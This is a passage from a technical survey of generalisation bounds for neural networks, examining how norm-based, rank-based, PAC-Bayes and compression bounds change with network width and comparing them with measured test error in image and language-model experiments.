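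3. The ReLU never changes faster than its input, so dropping it costs only a constant factor. What remains of each unit is a linear function whose weights lie in a ball of radius βⱼ around their starting values. As in the linear model, the complexity of that ball is of order βⱼX/√n.
4. Multiplying by αⱼ and adding up the units gives a main term of order (X/√n) · Σ αⱼβⱼ, divided by the margin.

Unlike in a linear model, the centre of the ball affects the complexity here, because the trained output weights V multiply the random features that the starting weights U₀ compute. This adds a second term, equal to the norm of V times the typical length of U₀x, divided by the product of √n and the margin.

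If αⱼ and βⱼ both shrink as 1/√h, the sum of αⱼβⱼ over the h units stays constant. In the trained networks, both shrank faster. If each fell as h^(−0.6), for example, the sum would fall as h^(−0.2), or by a factor of about 3.5 between 64 and 32,768 units.

Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that a wide random layer already contains most of the features the task requires, so training has less to change. Wider networks also needed fewer passes through the data. However, the sum of products need not keep falling. In a lazy network with output weights of order 1/√h, h hidden units that each move by about 1/√h together change the output by a fixed amount. The sum then settles at a positive value, as test error does. Neyshabur and colleagues did not compare how quickly the two approach their limits, so their experiment is evidence only that both fall as width grows.

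The derivation requires αⱼ and βⱼ to be fixed before training, but they are known only afterwards. To cover every possible outcome, Neyshabur and colleagues apply the result to a grid of values for all these numbers at once. The size of the grid grows exponentially with h, and its logarithm adds a term of order √(h/n) to the bound. With 50,000 training images, √(h/n) is about 0.05 at 128 units but 0.81 at 32,768, ignoring constants and logarithms. The additional term has no visible effect in the experiment because the main term is much larger. If someone reduced the main term to a useful size, the additional term would make the bound rise with width again. A second version of the theorem avoids this growth by using norms that give more weight to the largest units. Its main term is of the same order as the first version's when all units have similar norms, and larger otherwise.

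Neyshabur and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. Suppose the starting weights are zero and the number of input dimensions equals the number of hidden units and is at most n. Then, for some inputs, the complexity of the class is at least a constant times (X/√n) · Σ αⱼβⱼ. This remains true when the class also limits the spectral norm of the change in U. No proof can therefore improve the main term by more than a constant factor in general. As in the random-feature calculation, a substantially better bound has to come from a smaller class or from properties of the actual inputs.

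Each bound has the form √(C/n), where C is an effective capacity and n is the number of training examples, so the bound is less than 1 only when C is less than n. The marks on the capacity axis that Neyshabur and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 run from 10¹¹ to 10²⁰. With 50,000 training images, even a capacity of 10¹¹ gives a bound of about 1,400. Their bound improved on the parameter count only above 1,024 units. They call the values very loose and recommend the bounds for comparing networks. In one such comparison, dividing the margins by their measure correctly separated networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones.

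### The same bounds as the training set grows

A bound that falls with width can still fail to track test error as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks on MNIST with training sets of different sizes n, updating the weights after every example. They used the same margin-based stopping rule as for the concentric spheres. At depth 5 and width 1,024, test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the bounds based on spectral norms and distance from initialisation (the fourth and fifth in the table above) rose at least as fast as n^0.68.

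Other widths gave similar results, apart from a very wide and shallow network:

| Width | Growth of the bounds | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | n^0.94 | 8.7 times as large |
| 1,024 | n^0.68 | 4.8 times as large |
| 2,000 | n^0.79 | 6.2 times as large |
| 50,000, one hidden layer | n^(−0.066) | 14 per cent smaller |

The exponent does not change steadily with width. The widest network also had the fewest layers, and Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behave better in shallower networks, so the last row does not isolate an effect of width. In that network, test error fell as n^(−0.35), so ten times as much data lowered it by about 55 per cent. The comparison for that network includes the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues without its √(h/n) term, which alone would be about 0.9 with all 60,000 MNIST training images.

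The numerators of the bounds cause the growth. At width 1,024, the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Choosing a different centre for the ball would not help much, because the distance between two networks that started from the same weights but learned from separate training sets grew in much the same way. Any ball that contains both networks must have a radius of at least half that distance. A larger margin does not solve the problem either. With the median margin on the training set, the bounds still grew as n^0.48, and half the training examples counted as errors.

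The MNIST labels had no added noise, so fitted label noise can't explain the growth here as it does in random-feature regression. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the randomness of the training updates causes it. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell as n^(−0.23) and test error as n^(−0.44). With the training set fixed at 16,384 images, smaller batches raised the bounds about a hundredfold, while test error fell slightly.

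Batch size therefore matters when comparing bounds from different experiments. Neyshabur and colleagues used batches of 64, which probably gave lower bounds than single-example updates would have. Some proofs also require particular training settings. Nagarajan and Kolter describe one width-independent bound that requires a learning rate inversely proportional to width, so it cannot describe what happens when only the width changes.

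### Path norms measured from initialisation

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained much smaller values for two-layer networks. For a network with one output, their complexity measure is

κ = Σ |vⱼ| · ‖uⱼ − uⱼ⁰‖,

where uⱼ⁰ is the starting value of uⱼ. They call κ a path norm. It differs from the path norm in the MNIST experiments of Wang and colleagues, which adds up products of squared weights and measures them from zero.

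This is the same sum of products that Neyshabur and colleagues had for a class fixed in advance, but Lei and Xie's proof also covers networks whose individual distances are not known beforehand. They limit only the total norms of V and U − U₀. They treat hidden units that barely moved as one group and sort the rest into bands, within each of which the distance varies by at most a factor of two. This produces many small classes of functions, and combining them adds only a term that depends on the square root of the logarithm of their number. The term √(h/n) therefore disappears, and width contributes a slowly growing factor, which is about 7.8 for 64 hidden units and 11.5 for 262,144 by their formula.

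With one output, the path norm is at most the product of the Frobenius norms of V and U − U₀. It can be much smaller if the hidden units move by different amounts. For example, if all output weights have the same size and only one hidden unit moves, it is smaller by a factor of √h.

Lei and Xie tested their bound on two tasks: telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with 13,007 MNIST images and up to 262,144 hidden units, and telling aeroplanes from cars, with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and up to 131,072 hidden units. At the largest width, the network had about 20,000 parameters per training example. They scaled every input to length 1 and repeated each run with five random seeds. Of the bounds they compared, only theirs stayed below 1 throughout.

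This result depends on subtracting the starting weights. Under the usual Kaiming initialisation, the path norm measured from zero is about 1.6√h before training begins, where h is the number of hidden units. With Lei and Xie's constants for the corresponding older bound and the 13,007 MNIST images, that bound is already vacuous for an untrained network with more than about 300 hidden units, although the network's generalisation gap is tiny.

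The path norm measured from initialisation hardly changed with width, as one would expect of lazy networks, whose h products are each of order 1/h. But a bound that stays flat as width grows can't predict that extra width lowers test error. Lei and Xie compare the bounds with one another but not with test error at each width. Their experiment therefore shows that width need not make a bound vacuous, but it doesn't test whether the bound tracks test error.

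Both tasks have roughly balanced classes, so guessing at random gives an error of about 0.5, and a bound between 0.5 and 1 does not show that the network has learned anything. The bound limits the gap between training and test loss, so the training loss must be added to it to get a guarantee on test error. Training stopped when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. The networks therefore may not have fitted their training sets, and stopping early keeps the weights close to their starting values. Neyshabur and colleagues had trained on all ten classes for up to 1,000 passes.

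Finally, the bound retains a term for the random features at the start of training, which can grow with width. Lei and Xie state that its main ingredient, the typical length of U₀x, does not increase under Kaiming initialisation. That requires the variance of the hidden weights to shrink as 1/h, but in the usual version the variance depends on the number of inputs instead, so the length grows as √h. With 1,024 inputs and output weights near their initial size, the term would then rise from about 0.003 at 64 units to 0.2 at 262,144, still below 1 before constant factors.

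Like Neyshabur and colleagues, Lei and Xie prove a lower bound for their class. It contains a corresponding term for the random features, so a better proof for the same class cannot remove that term. The lower bound also limits how much the upper bound can be improved using only the total norms of V and U − U₀. The bound can be smaller for a network whose path norm is much smaller than the product of those norms, which is why κ gives lower values in practice.

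### Width factors in deeper networks

For deeper networks, many bounds contain the width explicitly. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, set out the argument behind the bound with spectral norms and total distance, which shows where its factor of √h comes from:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight. The complexity cost of the noisy network is proportional to the squared distance of its weights from a fixed centre, divided by σ². More noise therefore makes the bound smaller.
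2. The noise must not change any output by more than a fraction of the margin, because otherwise the noisy network would say little about the original one.
3. In a layer with h inputs and h outputs, the noise has a spectral norm of about σ√h, up to logarithmic factors. To keep its effect on the outputs fixed, σ² has to shrink as 1/h.
4. The cost is therefore multiplied by h, and the bound, which contains its square root, by √h.

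The factor comes from treating all weights alike. Yi and colleagues instead choose the noise according to how sensitive the outputs are to each part of a layer, so weights that affect the outputs less can receive more noise. They recover several older bounds as special cases and tighten others. The improvement depends on how uneven the sensitivities are, and norms that grow with width would still raise the bound.

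Another approach uses the rank of the layers, meaning the number of independent directions in which a layer's output can vary. Deep networks trained with a weight penalty tend towards layers of low rank, and in theory the data determine that rank, not the width. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* proves a bound that exploits this. For L layers of width h and rank r, it is of order

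L · √(rh/n),

up to logarithmic factors, whereas the corresponding parameter-count bound is of order Lh/√n. With five layers of 1,000 units and rank 10, the first drops below 1 at about 250,000 training examples and the second at about 25 million, before constants and logarithms.

This bound is much smaller, but it still rises with width, while test error falls. If the rank stays at 10 while the width grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the bound rises by a factor of about 3.2, compared with 10 for the parameter-count bound. For the bound to decrease, the rank would have to fall faster than 1/h, and this cannot continue for long because no useful layer has a rank below 1. The theorem also covers layers that are only approximately low-rank, by replacing the rank with a norm of the layer's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. The explicit width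 factor is then between h^(1/2) and h^(3/4), depending on the norm, so the norms would have to shrink quickly to offset it.

The paper also cites a PAC-Bayes bound for two-layer networks that has no explicit factor of width and is below 1 in several cases. However, known ways of converting PAC-Bayes bounds into guarantees for a single network reintroduce a factor of width.

### A bound that does not need the trained weights

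All the norm-based bounds above require someone to train the network at each width before computing them. Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that such norms depend on width and on the training process in ways that are hard to analyse or control. Their own bound depends on the function that the network is trying to learn. For regression with d inputs, noise variance s² and a target function of norm M, it is of order

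M² · h^(−(d+3)/d) + (s² + M²) · min(hd ln n/n, √(d ln n/n)).

The first term is the error from approximating the target with h hidden units, and it falls with width. The second term is the error from having only n examples, and it rises with width until h reaches about √(n/(d ln n)), then stays constant. The bound can therefore show double descent, falling, rising and then falling again as the network widens.

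Past the turning point, the bound falls as the network widens, as it should, and for inputs with many dimensions its width-dependent term falls at nearly 1/h. That matches the rate measured in wide networks with small training sets, but the excess error in those networks came largely from random initialisation. Wang and Lin's theory has no term for random initialisation, because it assumes that training finds the best weights for a suitably penalised loss.

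Their example with d = 6, n = 1,000 and s² = M² also shows how little of the bound depends on width. If s² = M² = 1 and constants are ignored, the second term levels off at 0.41 by about five hidden units. The first term is 0.03 at ten units and 0.001 at a hundred. Beyond that, the bound is flat, and only more data can lower it.

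## Studies that compare complexity measures across many trained models

Most width sweeps cover a few architectures with one set of training choices each. Two large studies instead trained about 10,000 networks or more, computed dozens of complexity measures for each one, and checked whether the measures ranked the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. In both studies, the effect of changing width was among the hardest to predict, partly because width had little effect on test error over the range tested.

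### How the ranking works

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven settings: width, depth, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight penalty and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They repeated this set five times and ran it once on SVHN, training more than 10,000 networks in total. The three widths were 192, 384 and 768 channels per layer.

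Training stopped for each network when its cross-entropy loss on the training data reached 0.01. If training had stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data instead, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in test error. Almost every network classified over 99 per cent of its training images correctly, so ranking the networks by generalisation gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test error.

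Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks to see whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. The score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for a complete reversal and about 0 for a random ordering.

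A single score for all the networks can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth but orders networks of equal depth at random. It would score 0.36 over all pairs, despite containing no information about the other six settings. They therefore also computed a separate score for each setting. For width, they calculated the rank correlation within each group of three networks that differed only in width, then averaged these correlations. The depth-only measure's seven separate scores average 0.11.

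### Scores when only width changes

The table gives the width scores for ten measures, with the average over all seven settings for comparison. Sharpness is how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights.

| Measure | Width, CIFAR-10 | Width, SVHN | Average of seven settings, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Spectral norms and distance from initialisation | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.51 |
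| Distance from initialisation | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.34 |
| Norm of all weights | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Frobenius norms, adjusted for depth | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

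Parameter count always rises with width, so its score shows how often the wider network had the smaller gap. The score of −0.17 on CIFAR-10 means that this happened in about 59 per cent of comparisons. On SVHN, it happened in only about 52 per cent. A measure that always fell with width, such as 1/width, would score 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on SVHN.

That is a useful baseline for the other rows. The path norm scores barely higher, so its positive score may mean only that the norm usually falls as the network widens. Distance from initialisation scores almost the same as parameter count, which is what we would expect if it nearly always rose with width. In the two-layer networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, however, the hidden layer's distance fell with width. The spectral bound scores lower than parameter count, so it also tends to change in the wrong direction when the wider network has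 the larger gap.

The sharpness measures do better than the baseline on both datasets. For the last row of the table, Jiang and colleagues changed each weight in proportion to its size and searched for the largest change, in the worst direction, that kept the training error below 10 per cent. The measure is the inverse of that change, and it ordered about 63 per cent of the width comparisons correctly. However, it is only one ingredient of a bound, and the complete bound they derived from it scored −0.171 for width and −0.909 for depth, the same as parameter count.

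No measure in the study scored above 0.27 for width on CIFAR-10, and the best score was higher for each of the other six settings. Jiang and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true generalisation gap and scored the result as if it were a measure, which helps show how hard the task was. The noisy gap scored 0.72 for depth but only 0.36 for width. A score of 0.36 would be expected if the gaps at two widths typically differed by about 1.3 percentage points, so a measure would have little to predict.

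One likely reason is that the widths span only a factor of four, compared with 4,096 in the sweep by Neyshabur and colleagues, and all three widths are large enough to fit the training data.

### How a good average can hide the wrong sign

The following numbers are invented. Eight networks differ in depth, learning rate and width, with two values of each. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Invented networks | Gap, narrow | Gap, wide | Measure, narrow | Measure, wide |
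|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, low learning rate | 12 | 11 | 60 | 65 |
| Shallow, high learning rate | 10 | 9 | 50 | 55 |
| Deep, low learning rate | 6 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Deep, high learning rate | 4 | 3 | 20 | 25 |

Widening the network always lowers the gap but raises the measure, so the measure misorders the 4 of the 28 possible pairs that differ in width alone. It orders the other 24 correctly because depth and learning rate have larger effects. Its rank correlation over all pairs is therefore (24 − 4)/28 ≈ 0.71. Averaging the separate scores of 1 for depth, 1 for learning rate and −1 for width gives 0.33, which is still positive. With seven settings, a measure that always misorders networks by width but orders them correctly by the other six settings would average 0.71.

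Jiang and colleagues found that the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms had an average score of 0.12 and a depth score of −0.91. They then took the d-th root of this product, where d is the number of layers, and multiplied it by d. This raised the depth score to 0.91 and the average to 0.38, among the best in the study. The width score stayed at −0.10 because networks that differ only in width have the same d, so the adjustment cannot change their order.

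Rank correlation does not measure the rate or value of a bound, because squaring a measure, taking its logarithm or multiplying it by a million leaves every score unchanged. The scores depend only on the direction of each difference, so two networks that differ by a hundredth of a percentage point count as much as two that differ by ten points.

Correlation also doesn't show that a low measure causes a small gap, since a change in width could affect both independently. Jiang and colleagues tried to address this with a second test, based on how much information a measure gives about the gap once one or two of the settings are known. The test ignores the sign of the relationship, so a measure that consistently ranks models in the wrong order can score well, even though it would be no use as a bound. The spectral bound did best among the main norm-based measures they compared, although its rank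 correlation with the gap was negative for every setting.

### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory should hold in every situation it claims to cover, so an average across situations is the wrong summary. They trained 10,000 networks of a similar design on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using ten random seeds for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training examples. They used no dropout or weight penalty.

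An environment here is a pair of combinations of settings that differ in only one setting. With ten networks for each combination, an environment contains 100 pairs of networks. A measure's sign-error is the share of these pairs that it orders wrongly, with more weight on pairs whose test errors clearly differ. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error over all environments, so it is 1 if the measure orders every pair wrongly in even one environment.

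All 24 measures failed by this standard, because each always predicted the wrong direction in at least one environment. Most were reliable when only the number of training examples changed, but every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1 when only the width changed.

The width result rests on 328 of the 4,000 environments in which only width changed. Dziugaite and colleagues removed the rest because the differences in test error could be noise. Their filter uses Hoeffding's inequality, and with 10,000 test images it discards any pair of networks whose test errors differ by less than about two percentage points. This threshold is cautious, because for an error rate near 20 per cent the choice of test images produces a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points per network. The filter therefore probably removes many real effects of width. The widths also ranged only from 200 to 400 channels.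 If the excess error shrank as 1/width, the widest networks would still have half the excess of the narrowest.

A measure with a robust sign-error of 1 can still be right most of the time. On CIFAR-10 alone, most measures did poorly on average when width changed, but the path norm and a PAC-Bayes measure based on sharpness relative to weight size did better. On SVHN alone, Dziugaite and colleagues found that another PAC-Bayes measure had a sign-error above 0.01 in only 16 width environments, all with the shallowest networks, high learning rates and fewer than 50,000 training examples. This breakdown is more useful than an average because it identifies the conditions under which the measure fails.

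They also tested whether the measures could predict the size of the gap between training and test error. For each measure, they chose the scale and offset that best matched the measured gaps in the worst case. Many measures then predicted the gap better than a constant did, with the path norm and the sharpness-based PAC-Bayes measures among the best. But they fitted the scale and offset using test errors, so this result does not make the original bounds any less vacuous.

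### Objections from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures change far too much in response to small changes in training. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on pictures of clothing, using different optimisers and learning rates. Test error barely changed between these settings, but the path norm changed greatly. With ordinary gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 for small training sets and fell as the sets grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as the sets grew. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back above 100,000.

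Zhang and Louis did not vary width, but their finding matters for width sweeps because networks of different widths often need different learning rates, and retuning could change the path norm by more than the width does. They also found parameter count to be among the most stable measures. Since parameter count rises with width while test error falls, stability alone is a poor guide to whether a measure predicts the effect of width.

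One recommended alternative is a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. This bound was close to the test error and followed it across datasets and sample sizes. Its calculation treats the network as a Gaussian process, which describes the infinitely wide limit, so the bound cannot show what a finite network gains from extra width.

Another objection to the earlier studies is that some of their measures, the PAC-Bayes bound and the worst-case sharpness bound, merge sharpness and the weight norm into one number. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat sharpness and complexity separately. They consider only pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and count how often that network has the larger generalisation gap. With suitable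 definitions, this was rare in most of their settings, especially when they measured sharpness using fairly large changes to the weights.

The scores of Jiang and colleagues support separating the weight norm from the rest of each bound when predicting the effect of width. Removing the norm from the PAC-Bayes bound barely changed its average score, from 0.36 to 0.35, but raised its width score from −0.09 to 0.06. Removing it from the worst-case sharpness bound raised the width score from 0.19 to 0.26. The norm therefore worsened the predictions about width, which the average scores do not show.

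The method of Cheng and colleagues is poorly suited to cases where sharpness falls with width while the norm rises. It counts a pair of networks only if one is lower on both measures, so it would exclude these pairs. Their main comparisons also keep the architecture fixed and vary the training settings, so they provide little evidence about width.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of Jiang and colleagues to blurred, noisy and otherwise altered CIFAR-10 images. Sharpness measures again looked promising on the unaltered test images, but a measure that ranked networks well on those images did not reliably do so on the altered ones. The best measures also varied with the architecture and the kind of alteration.

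### What the impossibility theorem rules out

These studies test whether existing complexity measures predict the gap between training and test error. Gastpar and colleagues asked whether any bound could be uniformly tight, meaning close to the test error, with high probability, for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They found that for sufficiently large networks, no estimate made from the training set and the fitted model can always come within about 1/8 of the test error. In their view, this limit applies to the usual bounds based on parameter count, Rademacher complexity, spectral norms, Frobenius norms, path norms and sharpness, although they acknowledge that others may classify some of these differently.

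The proof compares two situations, much as Bartlett and Long did for regression. For example, there might be 1,000 images and a class of networks that can label them in every possible way. Coin tosses determine the true labels, and the training set consists of 500 examples drawn from those images.

1. In one situation, the learner has a built-in preference for one labelling, which happens to be the true one. It fits the training set and has a test error of zero.
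2. In the other, the learner picks at random among all labellings that fit the training set. At least 500 images are not in the training set, and it gets about half of them wrong, so its test error is at least about 25 per cent.
3. In both situations, the fitted model is equally likely to be any labelling that agrees with the training set. A bound computed from the two therefore has the same distribution of values in both.
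4. The true errors differ by at least 25 percentage points, so no single value can be within 12.5 points of both.

This gives the figure of 1/8. For a set of d images and n training examples, the general value is (d − n)/(4d).

A bound that exceeded the test error by 0.3 at every width would fail this test, yet it would predict exactly how test error changes with width. Gastpar and colleagues also stress that their theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular algorithm and dataset.

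However, a similar argument to theirs applies to whether test error rises or falls with width. Suppose a narrow and a wide network both fit the training set but disagree on the remaining images. Widening has raised the test error if the narrow network's labels for those images are correct, and lowered it if the wide network's are. A bound computed from the training set and the two networks has the same values in both cases, so it must get the direction wrong in one of them. Such a bound can therefore track the effect of width only on data with some structure that favours the wider network, as images usually seem to have.

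A second theorem by Gastpar and colleagues shows that if an algorithm learns certain sets of tasks well from few examples, no estimate of its test error can be accurate for all tasks, even if the estimate uses a full description of the algorithm. The algorithm's bias towards some tasks makes it fail on others whose training sets look the same. In one example, the algorithm must learn whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd or even, and any estimate of its test error is off by at least 25 percentage points in a substantial share of cases.

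In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) narrowed the question to a fixed collection of distributions and required only that an estimate be accurate on average over the collection, with the algorithm known. Algorithms whose inductive biases make them unstable still have no tight bound, while those whose loss is sufficiently stable do. For neural networks, the question is then whether training is stable enough on realistic data, and whether extra width makes it more stable.

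## Compression bounds for larger networks and language models

A small computer file may be enough to describe a network with millions of weights. Compression bounds measure complexity by the size of that file rather than by a parameter count or a norm. They have given non-vacuous guarantees for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. However, in the experiments that come closest to changing width alone, the bounds rise as the network gets wider.

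### Charging each model for its description

The bound for a finite class allows every model the same gap between training and test error. The countable-class bound allows a smaller gap for models with short descriptions and a larger one for the rest:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a code that gives each model f its own string of L(f) bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−L(f)) then add up to at most 1.
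2. Allow each model a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L(f)), and apply Hoeffding's inequality to it with that probability.
3. Add up the failure probabilities. The total is at most δ.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the following therefore holds for all models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap of f ≤ √((L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits. With δ = 0.05, the gap between its test and training error is at most 0.24, so a training error of 10 per cent guarantees a test error of at most 34 per cent. Storing 100,000 weights at 32 bits each would instead give a limit of 4.7. The bound is vacuous once the file exceeds about 2.9 bits per training example, which is about 18 kilobytes here. The file must also record choices made along the way, so trying eight combinations of settings and keeping the best adds three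 bits.

This is still uniform convergence, because with high probability the bound holds for every model in the class at once. The proof limits the largest ratio of a model's gap to its own allowance rather than the largest gap, so the class can include networks that fit random labels without loosening the guarantee for a simple network. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so the same allowances also give a two-sided bound at twice the failure probability. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument applies to that two-sided bound, and a version of the argument applies to PAC-Bayes bounds.

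PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single model with a random one. Suppose a code spends ten bits on each of 1,024 models, and 256 of them fit the data equally well. Naming one of them costs ten bits, but drawing one at random from the 256 costs only two, because it does not matter which one comes up. In general, let P be a distribution over models chosen before seeing the data (the prior), and Q the distribution chosen afterwards. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P. A standard version of the bound is

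average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2)/(2n − 1)),

where both averages are over models drawn from Q. If Q is a single model and P gives it probability 2^(−L(f)), the divergence is L(f) ln 2, and the result is almost the countable-class bound.

### Randomised networks of different widths

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first nonvacuous bounds for trained networks with far more parameters than examples. They trained their networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After ordinary training, they gave each weight its own Gaussian noise and adjusted the means and variances to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the bound's complexity term depended partly on the distance from initialisation.

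| Hidden layers | Width | Parameters | Test error, trained network | Test error, randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |

The bound is far tighter than bounds based on counting parameters, and it is vacuous, as it should be, for a network trained on random labels. But it rises with width at both depths, while test error hardly changes. With two hidden layers, a sevenfold increase in parameters raised the divergence by about half. Dziugaite and Roy point out that larger networks have more symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units, which their calculation ignores, so the best possible bound could be considerably lower. The guarantee also covers only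 the randomised network, whose test error is about twice that of the trained one.

### Compressed image networks

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied a compression bound to networks trained in the usual way and then compressed. The paper describes its bounds as far from tight. It estimates that a network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. The countable-class formula would then limit the gap between training and test accuracy to about 0.26, compared with a true gap of 0.20.

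Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the network easy to compress from the start. They wrote its weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ holds the random starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only w. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the file needs to contain only w, rounded to a few possible values, and the settings used.

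The best bound for CIFAR-10 came from 3,500 trained parameters stored in 1.2 kilobytes. It limited the test error to 58.2 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing. The compressed size accounts for roughly 26 percentage points of the bound, so the compressed network must still misclassify about a third of its training images. The bound is therefore of little use for predicting the test error of a network that fits its training data perfectly. The bounds were 11.6 per cent on MNIST and 93.5 per cent on ImageNet, where guessing gives an error of 99.9 per cent.

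In the same paper, Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using 4 to 192 channels in the first layers and twice as many in the later ones. Wider networks compressed by a larger factor, but their compressed size still grew slowly, and the bound grew with it. The bound was lowest at 16 channels, where the network has slightly more parameters than there are training images, so it moved in the wrong direction over most of the overparameterised range.

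In a second sweep, Lotfi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong, and kept the length of w at 35,000. This time the bound rose and then fell again as width increased, much like the test error. Fixing the length of w largely fixes the file size, so the second descent must come mainly from a better fit to the training data. The allowance is also large, and would be about 0.70 at two bits per number. They expect the bound to rise again at larger widths.

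### Language models on a fixed dataset

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss in bits then cannot exceed log₂(V/α).

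They trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on a fixed collection of web pages, using a nonlinear compression method that combines w with low-rank changes to the weights. In 2022 they had suggested that nonlinear methods might make larger networks more compressible than smaller ones. The results were nearly flat:

| Parameters | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
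| 124 million | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| 354 million | 11.96 | 96.0% |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 96.7% |
| 773 million | 12.10 | 96.2% |
| 849 million | 12.01 | 96.5% |

Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models have better bounds. All four larger models have a lower bound on the loss than the smallest one, even though the researchers tuned the smallest most thoroughly. But the largest improvement is 0.17 bits, there is no steady trend among the larger models, and the error-rate bounds do not improve with size. Depth and the number of attention heads changed along with width.

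The bounds also apply to much worse models than the ones people use. The compressed 124-million-parameter model had a validation loss of 10.5 bits and produced ungrammatical text, while the same architecture trained normally had a loss of 4.35 bits. For the normally trained model, the bound was 70.8 bits, far above the 15.6 bits that random guessing would give.

The main obstacle was having too few examples, because tokens within a document depend on one another and the proof had to treat each document as a single example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction with Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. The number of examples rose to 9 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 1.2 trillion for the LLaMA models.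 The compressed file could then be much larger, so they could compress existing models just by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation).

| Models | Parameters | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| | 355 million | 8.50 | |
| | 774 million | 10.47 | |
| LLaMA 2, two bits per weight | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| | 13 billion | 4.52 | |
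| | 70 billion | 6.14 | |
| Antibody models | 94 million | 1.62 | 4.86 |
| | 212 million | 2.06 | |
| | 377 million | 2.41 | |

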